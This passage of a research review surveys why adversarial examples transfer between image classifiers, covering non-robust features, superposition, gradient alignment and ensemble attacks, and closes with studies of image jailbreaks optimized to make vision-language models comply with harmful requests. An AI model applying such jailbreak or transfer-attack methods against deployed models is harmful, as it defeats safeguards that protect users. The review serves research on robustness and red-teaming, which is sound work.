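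They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

The symbol E means an average over the data. A feature is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed every image in the most harmful way allowed:

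E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong label.

An example with invented numbers shows why classifiers would use such features. Suppose two independent measurements distinguish cats from dogs, and each follows a bell curve. Measurement A averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign gives the right answer 84% of the time. Measurement B averages only +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so its sign is right 98% of the time. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 40.

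A typical cat then scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. An attacker who lowers A by 0.2 reduces the score to 4.8, but lowering B by the same amount reduces it to −3, and the classifier labels the cat a dog. A second classifier trained for accuracy on other cats and dogs would also learn to weight B heavily, so the same change would fool it. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general model of this type, in which vulnerability comes from a mismatch between how informative the features are and how the size of the attacker's changes is measured.

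Their main experiment tests whether real adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help to classify ordinary images. It has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong label for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every image of one class to the same other class.
3. Perturb the image slightly until the classifier gives it the chosen wrong label.
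4. Store the perturbed image with that wrong label. To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled: a picture of a cat may have the label "dog".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The perturbations had a Euclidean length of 0.5, a root-mean-square change of a little over 2 on the 255 scale. The new network classified ordinary photographs with accuracy far above the 10% expected from guessing. If the perturbations were meaningless noise that happened to confuse the first classifier, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real dogs from a cat picture labelled "dog".

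| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives lower accuracy but stronger evidence. When the wrong labels are random, an image's visible content is almost unrelated to its label, but the perturbation might still add a faint trace of the target class's robust features that the new network could learn from. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on the set with random labels, using only ten features known to be robust. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so robust features may explain a fair part of the 63.3%.

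With the fixed rule, a network that learned from visible content would do worse than guessing, because if every cat picture is labeled "dog", the network learns to call real cats dogs. Goh's linear classifier reached only 6.81% accuracy on this version, so there was no sign that robust features had helped. The 43.7% accuracy therefore probably comes from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in ordinary images of the target class.

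Ilyas and colleagues then linked these patterns to transfer. They built the fixed-rule training set with a ResNet-50 and trained networks of five different designs on it. The designs that reached higher accuracy on ordinary images after this training were also fooled more often, when trained ordinarily, by adversarial examples from the ResNet-50. This would be expected if transfer depends on how readily a design learns the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50. But five designs is a small sample, and those most like a ResNet-50 might score higher on both measures for some other reason.

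*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* objected that the new network might just be copying the first one, a process called distillation. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment works even when the two networks have different designs, so the new network cannot be copying the first one's weights. It may be copying the features the first one uses, but they say that is what they are claiming. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether these patterns should be called useful features at all, given that Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained with labels.

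### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

If every adversarial example used non-robust features that other networks also learn, it would be hard to find one that fools a single network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found them easily. He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack and ten more with different random starting weights. He then searched for images that the first network would give a chosen wrong label and the other ten would still classify correctly, by minimising

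L(f, x, wrong label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, correct label)

where L is the loss, f is the attacked network and f₁ to f₁₀ are the others. He tested the results on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the search.

Ordinary projected gradient descent with ε = 8/255 fooled the attacked network 99.6% of the time, and 52.1% of its attempts also made the new network give the chosen label. Nakkiran's method fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of its attempts transferred. With a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, the transfer rate was 82.5% for ordinary projected gradient descent and 1.7% for Nakkiran's method.

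He then repeated the relabelling experiment, moving every image's label to the next class. A new network trained on ordinary adversarial examples with ε = 8/255 classified 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly. One trained on the non-transferring examples classified only 2.5% correctly and gave the shifted label to 75.9%. It had learned to associate the images' visible content with the false labels, as one would expect if the perturbations held no useful patterns.

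Nakkiran concludes that the same network has both kinds of weakness, and that the search method determines which kind an attacker finds. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and had claimed only that non-robust features cause some adversarial examples. The new results strengthen the link they proposed, because a new network learns nothing from the perturbations that don't transfer. A set of adversarial examples that fails to transfer is therefore poor evidence that two models have no weaknesses in common, since the search may have missed the shared ones, as Nakkiran's was designed to do.

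Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns. He generated images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and mislabeled 10% of them. A simple linear rule can separate the two classes even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. He then trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the false ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust, so the weakness came from fitting the false labels.

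Transfer can also fail between two accurate models trained on the same images, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with a linear and a quadratic model that tell 3s from 7s. Adversarial examples initially transferred between the two at a rate above 60%. The researchers then marked two pixels at the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two pixels therefore always identifies the digit. A quadratic model can compute that product, but a linear model can't make use of the marks, because neither pixel alone indicates the class.

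After training on the marked images, both models still failed under small perturbations, but not the same ones. Altering the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic model but had no effect on the linear one, while ordinary gradient attacks on the linear model did not transfer to the quadratic one. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models. Tramèr and colleagues designed the mark to produce this result, and they leave open whether any real image collection has a similar property. Still, the result shows that a shared training set is not enough for transfer if the two models learn different features from it.

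### Perturbations that shift human judgements

If non-robust features really belong to the images, human vision might respond to some of them, even though Ilyas and colleagues describe them as incomprehensible to people. Two sets of experiments suggest that it does. In one, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool several networks at once and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations shifted people's choices between two categories toward the one the attacker had picked. Adding the same perturbation upside down had less effect, so a general loss of image quality does not explain the result.

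Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered toward "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 on a 0-to-255 scale. The effect was small, with choices much closer to an even split than to the near-certain success of such attacks on the networks. A slight preference in a forced choice is also very different from mistaking one object for another. Still, human brains differ from these networks in both design and training, so the results favour explanations based on the images over explanations based on similar weights.

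### Interference between packed features

The fourth explanation concerns how a network represents the patterns it uses, which the data account doesn't describe. A layer of a network outputs a list of numbers called activations, and many researchers think that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. A layer with 512 activations has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. Networks often have more features to represent than this allows, but they can fit more in by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

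The cost of superposition is interference. Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, and each direction has length 1. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

The first term is the true strength of feature j. The rest is false signal from features whose directions overlap with vⱼ. On ordinary images most features are absent, so the false signal is small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the sign of each so that their contributions add up. For example, 100 features that each overlap with vⱼ by 0.1 and have a strength of 0.05 would add 0.5 to the reading for feature j, even if feature j is absent.

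Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether more superposition makes a network easier to attack. They used a toy network trained to compress 100 features into 20 activations and then reconstruct them. This network uses more superposition when each feature appears more rarely, because rare features seldom interfere with each other. They trained 30 such networks, varying how often features appeared, and found that vulnerability rose with the amount of superposition. Vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features also matters.

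Conversely, adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated against it, reduced superposition in the toy networks. Gorton and Lewis found that features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary networks they examined as in the robust ones.

Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, so the ResNet-18 experiments used sparse autoencoders, small networks that try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. Rebuilding should be harder when more features overlap. Sparse autoencoders rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately, which suggests that those networks had less superposition. Projected gradient descent attacks also raised the number of active features in the last layer examined from about 126 to 351, which is consistent with an attacker activating many features at once.

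Gorton and Lewis could not vary the amount of superposition in ResNet-18 and measure the effect on its robustness, so they could not say how much of its vulnerability superposition causes. They also did not test transfer. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They built a task in which each input is a list of numbers, each number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. One can therefore recompute the correct answer after any perturbation and check that the attack has not changed it. The network had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes, so the directions for different classes had to overlap.

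For this network, Stevinson and colleagues worked out that the best perturbation for turning class j into class k is proportional to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), where W is the matrix that compresses the input and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions used to read out the two classes. The attack therefore changes the evidence for an unrelated class whenever that class's direction overlaps with the difference between the other two. Projected gradient descent found nearly the same perturbation, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 is an exact match. A gradient-based attack should find this perturbation, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores.

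Stevinson and colleagues found that the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of features became more alike across networks. They also found that correlations in the data constrain this arrangement, so features that tend to appear together, or to exclude one another, end up in particular relative positions. Networks trained on similar data should therefore develop similar overlaps between features and fail under similar perturbations.

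The 5% and 98% figures come from the synthetic task. Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and three other image collections, most of them with a narrow layer inserted before the output. Attacks on these networks followed the pattern of overlaps between classes that the theory predicts. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but not the only possible cause.

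### How non-robust features and superposition fit together

Non-robust features could be one reason networks need superposition. A network that uses every pattern that helps its accuracy has to fit in many faint patterns alongside the obvious ones. Elimadi (*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, August 2026) proposes that adversarial training removes the faint patterns, leaving the network with fewer features to fit in.

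Elimadi used the same toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 activations, but chose in advance which features would be non-robust. He multiplied 30 features by 6 to represent robust features and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. He then trained networks with and without adversarial training at four levels of sparsity. The adversarially trained network dropped all 70 non-robust features, and only those, every time. The network trained without adversarial training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels of sparsity.

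In this account, adversarial training removes non-robust features, which leaves the network with less to represent, so its features overlap less. But the set-up made this outcome very likely. A weak feature never exceeded 0.2, while the attacker could change an input by a tenth of the average input length, or about 0.9 or more. An attack could therefore overwhelm any weak feature. Dropping a weak feature also raised the loss only slightly, because the loss depends on squared error and the strong features were 30 times larger.

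The weak features in this experiment also differ somewhat from what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. The toy network reconstructs its inputs and assigns no labels, so a weak feature cannot predict a class. Elimadi calls the set-up an approximation and says the next step is to test the idea on real networks.

The two accounts still disagree about what a perturbation does. According to Ilyas and colleagues, it adds real evidence for the wrong class, of the same kind found in ordinary images. Under superposition, it can activate features unrelated to the wrong class that overlap with it inside the network. One test would be to give a network enough room to represent every feature without overlap. If it stayed just as vulnerable, fragile patterns in the data would be the better explanation.

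### What each explanation predicts

The linear account predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between two models trained on the same data if both behave roughly like the linear classifier for that data, even if their designs differ. Strongly nonlinear models should share fewer failures. Training the two models on separate samples of the same kind of image should make little difference, because the linear classifier would hardly change. If the datasets come from different sources, transfer should depend on whether their best linear classifiers have similar weights.

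To predict transfer using the boundary account, researchers must measure where each model changes its answer along the attacked direction, because knowing the training data is not enough. An adversarial example should transfer if the perturbation is long enough to reach the target model's boundary, even if that boundary is farther away than the source model's. This holds whether or not the models learned from the same images.

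If non-robust features are the cause, two models trained on the same data should share failures to the extent that they learn the same fragile patterns. The linear and quadratic models in Tramèr and colleagues' altered task did not learn the same ones. Transfer should still occur between models trained on separate samples of the same kind of image, because those samples contain the same patterns. It should weaken between models trained on collections whose fragile patterns differ, such as photographs from different kinds of camera, even if the objects look the same to a person.

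Under the superposition account, two models need to pack their features similarly, as well as learn the same ones, to share adversarial examples. Two networks trained on the same data might therefore share fewer failures if one has far more room for features than the other. When the training data differ, transfer depends on which features occur together. Suppose grass and cows usually appear together in one collection of images and rarely in another, although both contain plenty of each. The data account predicts that a perturbation using a fragile pattern found in cows should transfer between models trained on the two collections. The superposition account predicts less transfer because the models would arrange their features differently.

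Most of the transfer experiments described so far cannot distinguish between these accounts. For instance, Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST. Both halves contained the same digits, fragile patterns and correlations, so all four accounts are compatible with the transfer they found.

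## Which differences between two models weaken transfer?

Fewer adversarial examples transfer between two models when their gradients point in different directions, or when the target model's loss changes only slowly as the image changes. Changing the architecture often weakens transfer more than changing the random seed, which seems to make little difference. Adversarial training protects a model against attacks crafted on normally trained models, but attacks crafted on the adversarially trained model also tend to transfer better to others.

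### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, calculated how much of an attack's effect should carry over to a second model. Suppose the attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x, and let ℓ be the target model's loss. If that loss is roughly linear near x, then

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · ∇ℓ(x)

The attacker cannot compute ∇ℓ(x), so they use the gradient of the source model's loss, ∇ℓ̂(x). Under a Euclidean perturbation budget ε, the step that raises the source's loss the most has length ε and follows that gradient:

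δ = ε ∇ℓ̂(x) / ‖∇ℓ̂(x)‖

Substituting this into the first formula gives the added loss on the target:

Δℓ = ε × ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ × cos θ

θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attacker with the target's weights could follow its gradient exactly, which makes cos θ equal to 1. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives transfer. In the linear example at the start of this report, the cosine was 0.2, and the perturbation lowered the second model's score by a fifth as much as the first's.

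Demontis and colleagues use a loss equal to minus the score for the correct class, so a two-class model misclassifies an image once the loss rises above zero. Suppose the target model's loss on an image is −0.5, the gradient of that loss has length 4, and ε is 0.5. A white-box attack adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the loss. If the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.3, a transferred attack adds 0.6, which raises the loss to 0.1, and the target misclassifies the image. With a cosine of 0.2, the attack adds only 0.4, so the target still classifies the image correctly.

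A smaller gradient in the target model weakens transfer in the same way. If the gradient's length were 2, the attack with a cosine of 0.3 would add 0.3 to the loss and fail. The attacker could still succeed by raising ε above 0.83 if the loss stayed roughly linear that far from the image.

The third factor is how much the source's loss depends on the particular images it learned from. Demontis and colleagues measure this as the variance of the loss at a given point across sources trained on different samples:

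V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²

The formula for a single step leaves out how much the source model's loss depends on the sample of data it was trained on. This matters when an attack takes many steps and climbs to a peak in that loss. If the peak would move or vanish after training on a different sample of data, the target probably has no peak in the same place. Regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions during training, tends to make the loss more stable across samples.

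To test the three factors, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each source on 5,900 different digits, and repeated the experiment ten times. They tried six kinds of classifier, each in a more regularized and a less regularized version. For the five kinds they could attack with gradients, the more regularized version had smaller gradients, was harder to fool and produced adversarial examples that transferred better. The cosine between two models' gradients also correlated with how much of the white-box error rate carried over.

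Gradient size is a useful guide to vulnerability only among models of the same kind. The less regularized logistic regression model had the largest gradients of any model but was not the most vulnerable.

A target can also fail without having much in common with the source. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, misclassified digits altered to fool most of the other models. One test in one tree checked whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack under a Euclidean budget changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this in every tree. Forests were much harder to fool when Demontis and colleagues attacked classifiers of Android apps and could alter only a few features of each app. The high transfer to forests on digits may therefore reflect their fragile thresholds more than any weakness they share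 with the source.

### Random seeds and training data

Two networks that differ only in their random seed usually share many adversarial examples. In Nakkiran's experiment on CIFAR-10, about half of the ordinary attacks on one ResNet-18 also made a newly trained copy predict the attacker's chosen label.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) trained ten ResNet-18s on the same dataset, changing only the random seed. It then searched for a single perturbation that would make the source networks classify 20 images of one class as another chosen class. The perturbation worked on new networks about as often as on the source networks, or slightly less often, and using more source networks made no clear difference. However, the limit on how much each value could change ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If those limits refer to pixels on a 0-to-1 scale, the largest would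 let the attacker replace the whole image, so high transfer would be less surprising.

Much of the transfer also remains when the two models are trained on separate samples of the same kind of image. Demontis and colleagues trained source and target models on different sets of digits, and attacks still transferred between them. When they cut the source's training set to a fifth of its size, the attacks caused similar error rates. An attacker may therefore need only a modest amount of data resembling the target's.

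Changing the kind of data has a clearer effect. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) altered the source models' training data in four ways: blending pairs of images, pasting part of one image into another, blanking out a patch, and softening the labels so that the correct class had a probability below 1. All four methods made the attacks transfer less well. They also lowered the cosine between the source's gradients and those of a target trained on the ordinary data, generally by more when the alteration was stronger. The methods that gave the most accurate source models were the worst for transfer.

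These altered images still came from the same original collections. There is less evidence about models trained on photographs taken in different places or with different cameras, where the non-robust features might differ. The deepfake study described earlier cannot isolate the effect of data, because its stricter test excluded any detector that shared either the target's design or its manipulated training images.

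### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

*Defense That Attacks*, a study from December 2025, gives transfer results for individual pairs of architectures. It collected 36 network designs, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, but tested transfer on a smaller set. The four source designs were DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and the small vision transformer ViT-Tiny. The targets were seven larger convolutional networks and a larger vision transformer, ViT-Base. The study attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each class, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255.

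The table shows how accurate the ordinary targets were on images made with ordinary sources, averaged over the study's results for each pair. Lower accuracy means more transfer.

| Source | Accuracy of the convolutional targets | Accuracy of the vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.5% | 83.8% |
| Convolutional networks | 27.3% | 52.4% |
| Vision transformer | 41.1% | 33.9% |

Attacks did more damage within each type than between types. The convolutional targets lost about 50 points under attacks from convolutional sources and 36 under attacks from the transformer. ViT-Base lost 50 points under attacks from ViT-Tiny and 31 under attacks from the convolutional networks. But the study used only one transformer as a source and one as a target, so it can't show whether ViT-Tiny's attacks transferred better to ViT-Base because both are transformers or because both belong to the same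 family.

The differences among convolutional networks were at least as large. Images made with DenseNet-121 cut the accuracy of its larger relative, DenseNet-201, to 8.45%, but left EfficientNetV2-L at 46.85%. The fact that two models are both convolutional is therefore a poor guide to how well an attack will transfer between them.

Architecture seems to matter even more when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used a ResNet-50 to alter 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with the same limit of 16/255. With an ordinary ResNet-50 and their strongest attack, DenseNet-121 gave the chosen label to 77.9% of the images and VGG-16 to 40.0%. The figure was 3.9% for a vision transformer and 0.4% for CLIP, which was trained to match images with written descriptions. CLIP differs from ResNet-50 in its design, training data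 and training goal, so its result doesn't show which of these differences reduced transfer.

### Adversarially trained sources

*Defense That Attacks* found that robust models are good sources of transferable adversarial examples, even though they are harder to fool. The next table gives the average accuracy of the eight ordinary and eight adversarially trained targets. Each figure under attack is averaged over 32 pairs of models.

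| Source | Accuracy of the ordinary targets | Accuracy of the adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary models | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained models | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarial training worked well as a defence against adversarial examples made on ordinary models. Adversarially trained targets lost only about 16 points of accuracy to these examples, while ordinary targets lost 45. When the examples were made on adversarially trained models, both groups of targets lost about 51 points.

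The robust sources lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points in robust and ordinary targets. The 13.2% makes the robust targets look more vulnerable because they started with lower accuracy. Relative to their starting accuracy, though, the robust targets did lose more, 80% compared with 66% for the ordinary ones.

Against ordinary targets, a robust source helped modestly, by about 6 points, though it did so in 27 of the 32 pairs. In most of the exceptions, the source and target were closely related. Images made with the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 reduced EfficientNet-B7's accuracy to 14.35%, while images made with the robust version reduced it only to 22.90%. The ordinary DenseNet-121 and ViT-Tiny also worked better than their robust versions against their larger relatives. An ordinary network probably relies on details that its relatives also use, and adversarial training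 makes it ignore some of them.

*Defense That Attacks* suggests that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same meaningful parts of an image. As evidence, it shows maps of the pixels that most influenced DenseNet-121's answer for a picture of an ostrich. The adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. A few such maps illustrate the idea but cannot show that this shared reliance caused the higher transfer.

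The two groups of models differed in other ways besides adversarial training. The ordinary models were pretrained, while the robust ones were trained for the study, with no image augmentation for the convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues found that several kinds of augmentation make a model's adversarial examples transfer less well, so part of the gap could come from how the ordinary models were trained.

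Four years earlier, Springer and colleagues had found that the amount of robustness affects transfer. They used versions of ResNet-50 trained against perturbations of different Euclidean lengths. The table shows the share of images that each target model assigned the attacker's chosen label.

| Training of the source | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
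| Adversarial, length 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial, length 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Attacks made on a slightly robust source model transferred better to every target than attacks made on a standard source. For convolutional targets, the best source was trained on perturbations of length about 0.1, and success fell as the source became more robust than that. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source ignores many of the non-robust features that ordinary targets use, so attacks made on it leave those features unchanged. Against adversarially trained targets, success kept rising with the source's robustness across the range they tested.

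This may explain why the robust sources in *Defense That Attacks* helped so much more against robust targets than against ordinary ones. The study trained them against changes of up to 2/255 in each value. On its 224 by 224 colour images, changing every value by that much gives a Euclidean length of about 3, well above the limit of 0.1 that worked best for Springer and colleagues. A limit on each value is not equivalent to a limit on Euclidean length, and the study tried only one level of adversarial training, so its results don't show whether weaker training would have made better sources for attacking ordinary models.

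Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall by two opposing effects of adversarially training the source. The training makes the source's loss smoother, so its gradient changes less between nearby points. They measure smoothness by the largest curvature of the loss around an image. A smoother loss should help transfer, because the attack is less likely to follow small bumps that only the source has. But the training also makes the source's gradients less like those of ordinary targets, which lowers cos θ. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, transfer rose with a little adversarial training and fell with more. In their account, the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of alignment only when there is a little adversarial training.

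They suspect that adversarial training lowers alignment because it shows the model images unlike any in the original dataset. In their experiments, training on blended and cut-up images also lowered alignment, which fits this explanation.

### Similarity inside the networks

Gradients describe how a model responds to small changes around one image. Some researchers instead compare the activations inside two networks, often with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). They run both networks on the same images and, for each network, make a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of images. CKA scores the similarity of the two tables from 0 to 1.

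*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes that a company testing its own classifier should attack it from some source models with high CKA scores and some with low ones. It cites earlier work in which CKA helped estimate how often attacks transferred, and in which most convolutional designs scored between 0.32 and 0.57. It suggests starting thresholds of about 0.55 for similar models and 0.35 for dissimilar ones, but does not test the proposal.

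How much the similarity between two models' activations matters depends on where the attacker makes the change. Gupta and colleagues show this with a network whose output is f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H activations. Rotating the activations, and rotating w to match, produces a network with different activations but the same output for every image. Any change to the pixels therefore changes both networks' outputs equally.

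A change made directly to the activations may not transfer. If Q is the rotation, adding δ to the activations changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). For a random rotation and the strongest attack on the first network, the ratio of the second effect to the first averages zero and typically has a size of 1/√H, where H is the number of activations. With 512 activations, that is about 0.04. Half the time, the change moves the second network's output in the opposite direction from the one the attacker wants.

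Gupta and colleagues checked this on their ten ResNet-18s. When they perturbed the activations instead of the pixels, the attack worked on the source network but rarely on the others. The attack transferred best at the first layer they tried, possibly because the networks' activations had not yet diverged much there.

A similar pattern appeared in language models. Attacks that replaced a model's internal code for words with other lists of numbers seldom worked on independently developed models. They often worked between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, which included the original and several stages of further training on three datasets. The average cosine between two models' activations was above 0.9 for the 13 versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models. CKA was above 0.99 for the 13 versions, but it also reached 0.99 for some pairs of independently developed models.

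CKA can be high even when one network's activations are a rotated version of another's, because rotation does not change how similar a network's activations are to one another. A high score therefore does not mean that a change designed for one model's activations will work on another's. This matters less for attacks on pixels, since two networks can share every adversarial image despite such a rotation. However, CKA only describes how networks respond to the images used in the comparison, and they may respond differently when an attack alters those images.

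The cosine between two models' gradients measures how closely the gradients' directions align. Computing it requires the weights of both models, so a company can do this when testing its own system, but an outside attacker who lacks the target's weights can't.

### Separating the models from the attack

In the formula Δℓ = ε × ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ × cos θ, the models and the image determine the gradient size and the cosine, and the attacker chooses ε. In real attacks, the attacker also makes other choices, which can change the transfer rate as much as changing the model does. Springer and colleagues used the same ordinary ResNet-50 to attack VGG-16 with different loss functions. Raising the probability of the chosen label succeeded 9.6% of the time, while raising the label's score before the network converts it to a probability succeeded 40.0% of the time.

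How much transfer weakens between convolutional networks and transformers also depends partly on the attack. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a plain ten-step attack fooled the vision transformer much less often than VGG-16, but the strongest attack closed most of that gap.

Averaging over several source models makes an attack less likely to overfit any one of them. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a part of length 1 shared by all models and a part of length 3 private to that model, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The gradients of one source and the target then have a cosine of 0.1. Averaging nine sources leaves the shared part at 1 but shrinks the private part to 3/√9 = 1, because the private parts point in different directions. The cosine with the target rises to 0.22. It cannot exceed 0.32 with any number of sources, because the target's gradient also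 has a private part.

Averaging over source models works less well if they share features that the target lacks, as networks from one family may. Nine near-copies would be little better than a single model, which helps explain why a varied set of sources can be more useful than a larger set of similar ones.

Averaging over transformed copies of an image has a similar effect and needs only one source model. Moving or resizing the image changes which details the network responds to, so a perturbation that still works on many altered copies is less likely to depend on a quirk in how the network processes one exact arrangement of pixels.

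Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned this reasoning into a theory, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2025. They treat models as random draws from all those that training might produce. Let L(x′) be the average loss of all such models on an altered image x′, and let x* be the altered image within the budget that gives the highest average. They define the transferability error as

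L(x*) − L(x′)

An attacker cannot compute L, so they maximize the average loss over the N source models they have. This resembles ordinary training, in which a model learns from a limited sample of images and must then work on new ones. In an ensemble attack, the source models take the place of the training images, and an adversarial example can overfit to them.

Yao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the transferability error that falls as the number of source models grows, provided the models do not depend too strongly on one another. The limit is also lower when the models are simpler, as measured by the size of their weights. Learning theory usually assumes that training examples are independent, but source models often learn from similar data, so the proof had to allow for dependence between the models.

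For squared-error loss, they also split the average loss into two parts:

L(x′) = (f̄(x′) − y)² + Var f(x′)

Here f̄ is the average prediction, y is the correct label, and Var f is the variance of the models' predictions. They call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. Increasing either lowers the transferability error, so they recommend sources that are both strong and diverse.

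However, a higher average loss doesn't always mean more models are fooled. Suppose the correct label is +1 and two models both predict −1. Both are wrong, and their average squared loss is 4. If they instead predict +0.5 and −2.5, the average prediction is still −1 and the average loss rises to 6.25, but the first model now gets the sign right.

Yao and colleagues tested the theory with 54 small networks, attacking a ResNet-18 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing images. Attacks succeeded more often with more source models, up to 18. The diversity term contributed little. On CIFAR-10 it sometimes fell as they added models, and it was about a hundredth the size of the vulnerability term. The experiments therefore provide stronger support for using more source models than for diversity as the theory defines it.

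Using simpler source models improved transfer only up to a point. In slides for the conference, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that transfer rose and then fell as they relaxed a limit on the size of the sources' weights. A source that is too restricted may learn too little of what the target uses.

### Image attacks on vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a written request and answer in text. Many combine an image network with a language model, using a small network called a connector to convert the image network's output into a form the language model can use. Adversarial images transfer between classifiers, so an image that manipulates one vision-language model might also manipulate others.

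In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer, using more than 40 models. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with harmful requests. They optimized each image against one of 30 source models and had the AI model Claude 3 Opus rate how harmful and useful the answers were. Every image worked on its source model but showed little or no transfer to any other model. Sharing the same image network or language model made no difference.

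Optimizing an image against more models did not improve transfer either. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized images against three sets of eight models, and each image worked on every model in its set but on none outside it. Finding such an image took about as many steps as attacking a single model, which suggests that an image can be changed in enough ways to exploit eight models at once without using a weakness that other models share.

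They then tested transfer between nearly identical models. They trained four models from the same starting weights, one on a single dataset and the others on that dataset plus more data. Images made with the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself. Images also transferred partly to later versions of the same model, but less with each further stage of training. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, close to the 30% without an attack.

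A small change in how a model was trained could prevent transfer completely. Some models are trained in two stages, first the connector alone and then the connector together with the language model. Others skip the first stage. Images made with a one-stage model had no effect on the two-stage version, although both had started from the same weights. Images made by attacking eight closely related models transferred strongly to every other target in this group, but still not at all to the two-stage model.

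The ensemble theory partly fits these results. Its basic form assumes that the source models and the target come from the same distribution of models. Eight models similar to the target come closer to meeting that condition than eight models with different components do.

Gupta and colleagues note that a second group independently failed to find transfer, and they propose an explanation based on their distinction between inputs and activations. They argue that the language model's natural input is text, and that an image reaches it only as a change to its activations. Each system's connector converts images in its own way, so a change to an image that works through one connector should fail through another. When they compared systems just after the connector, no two had similar activations for the same images.

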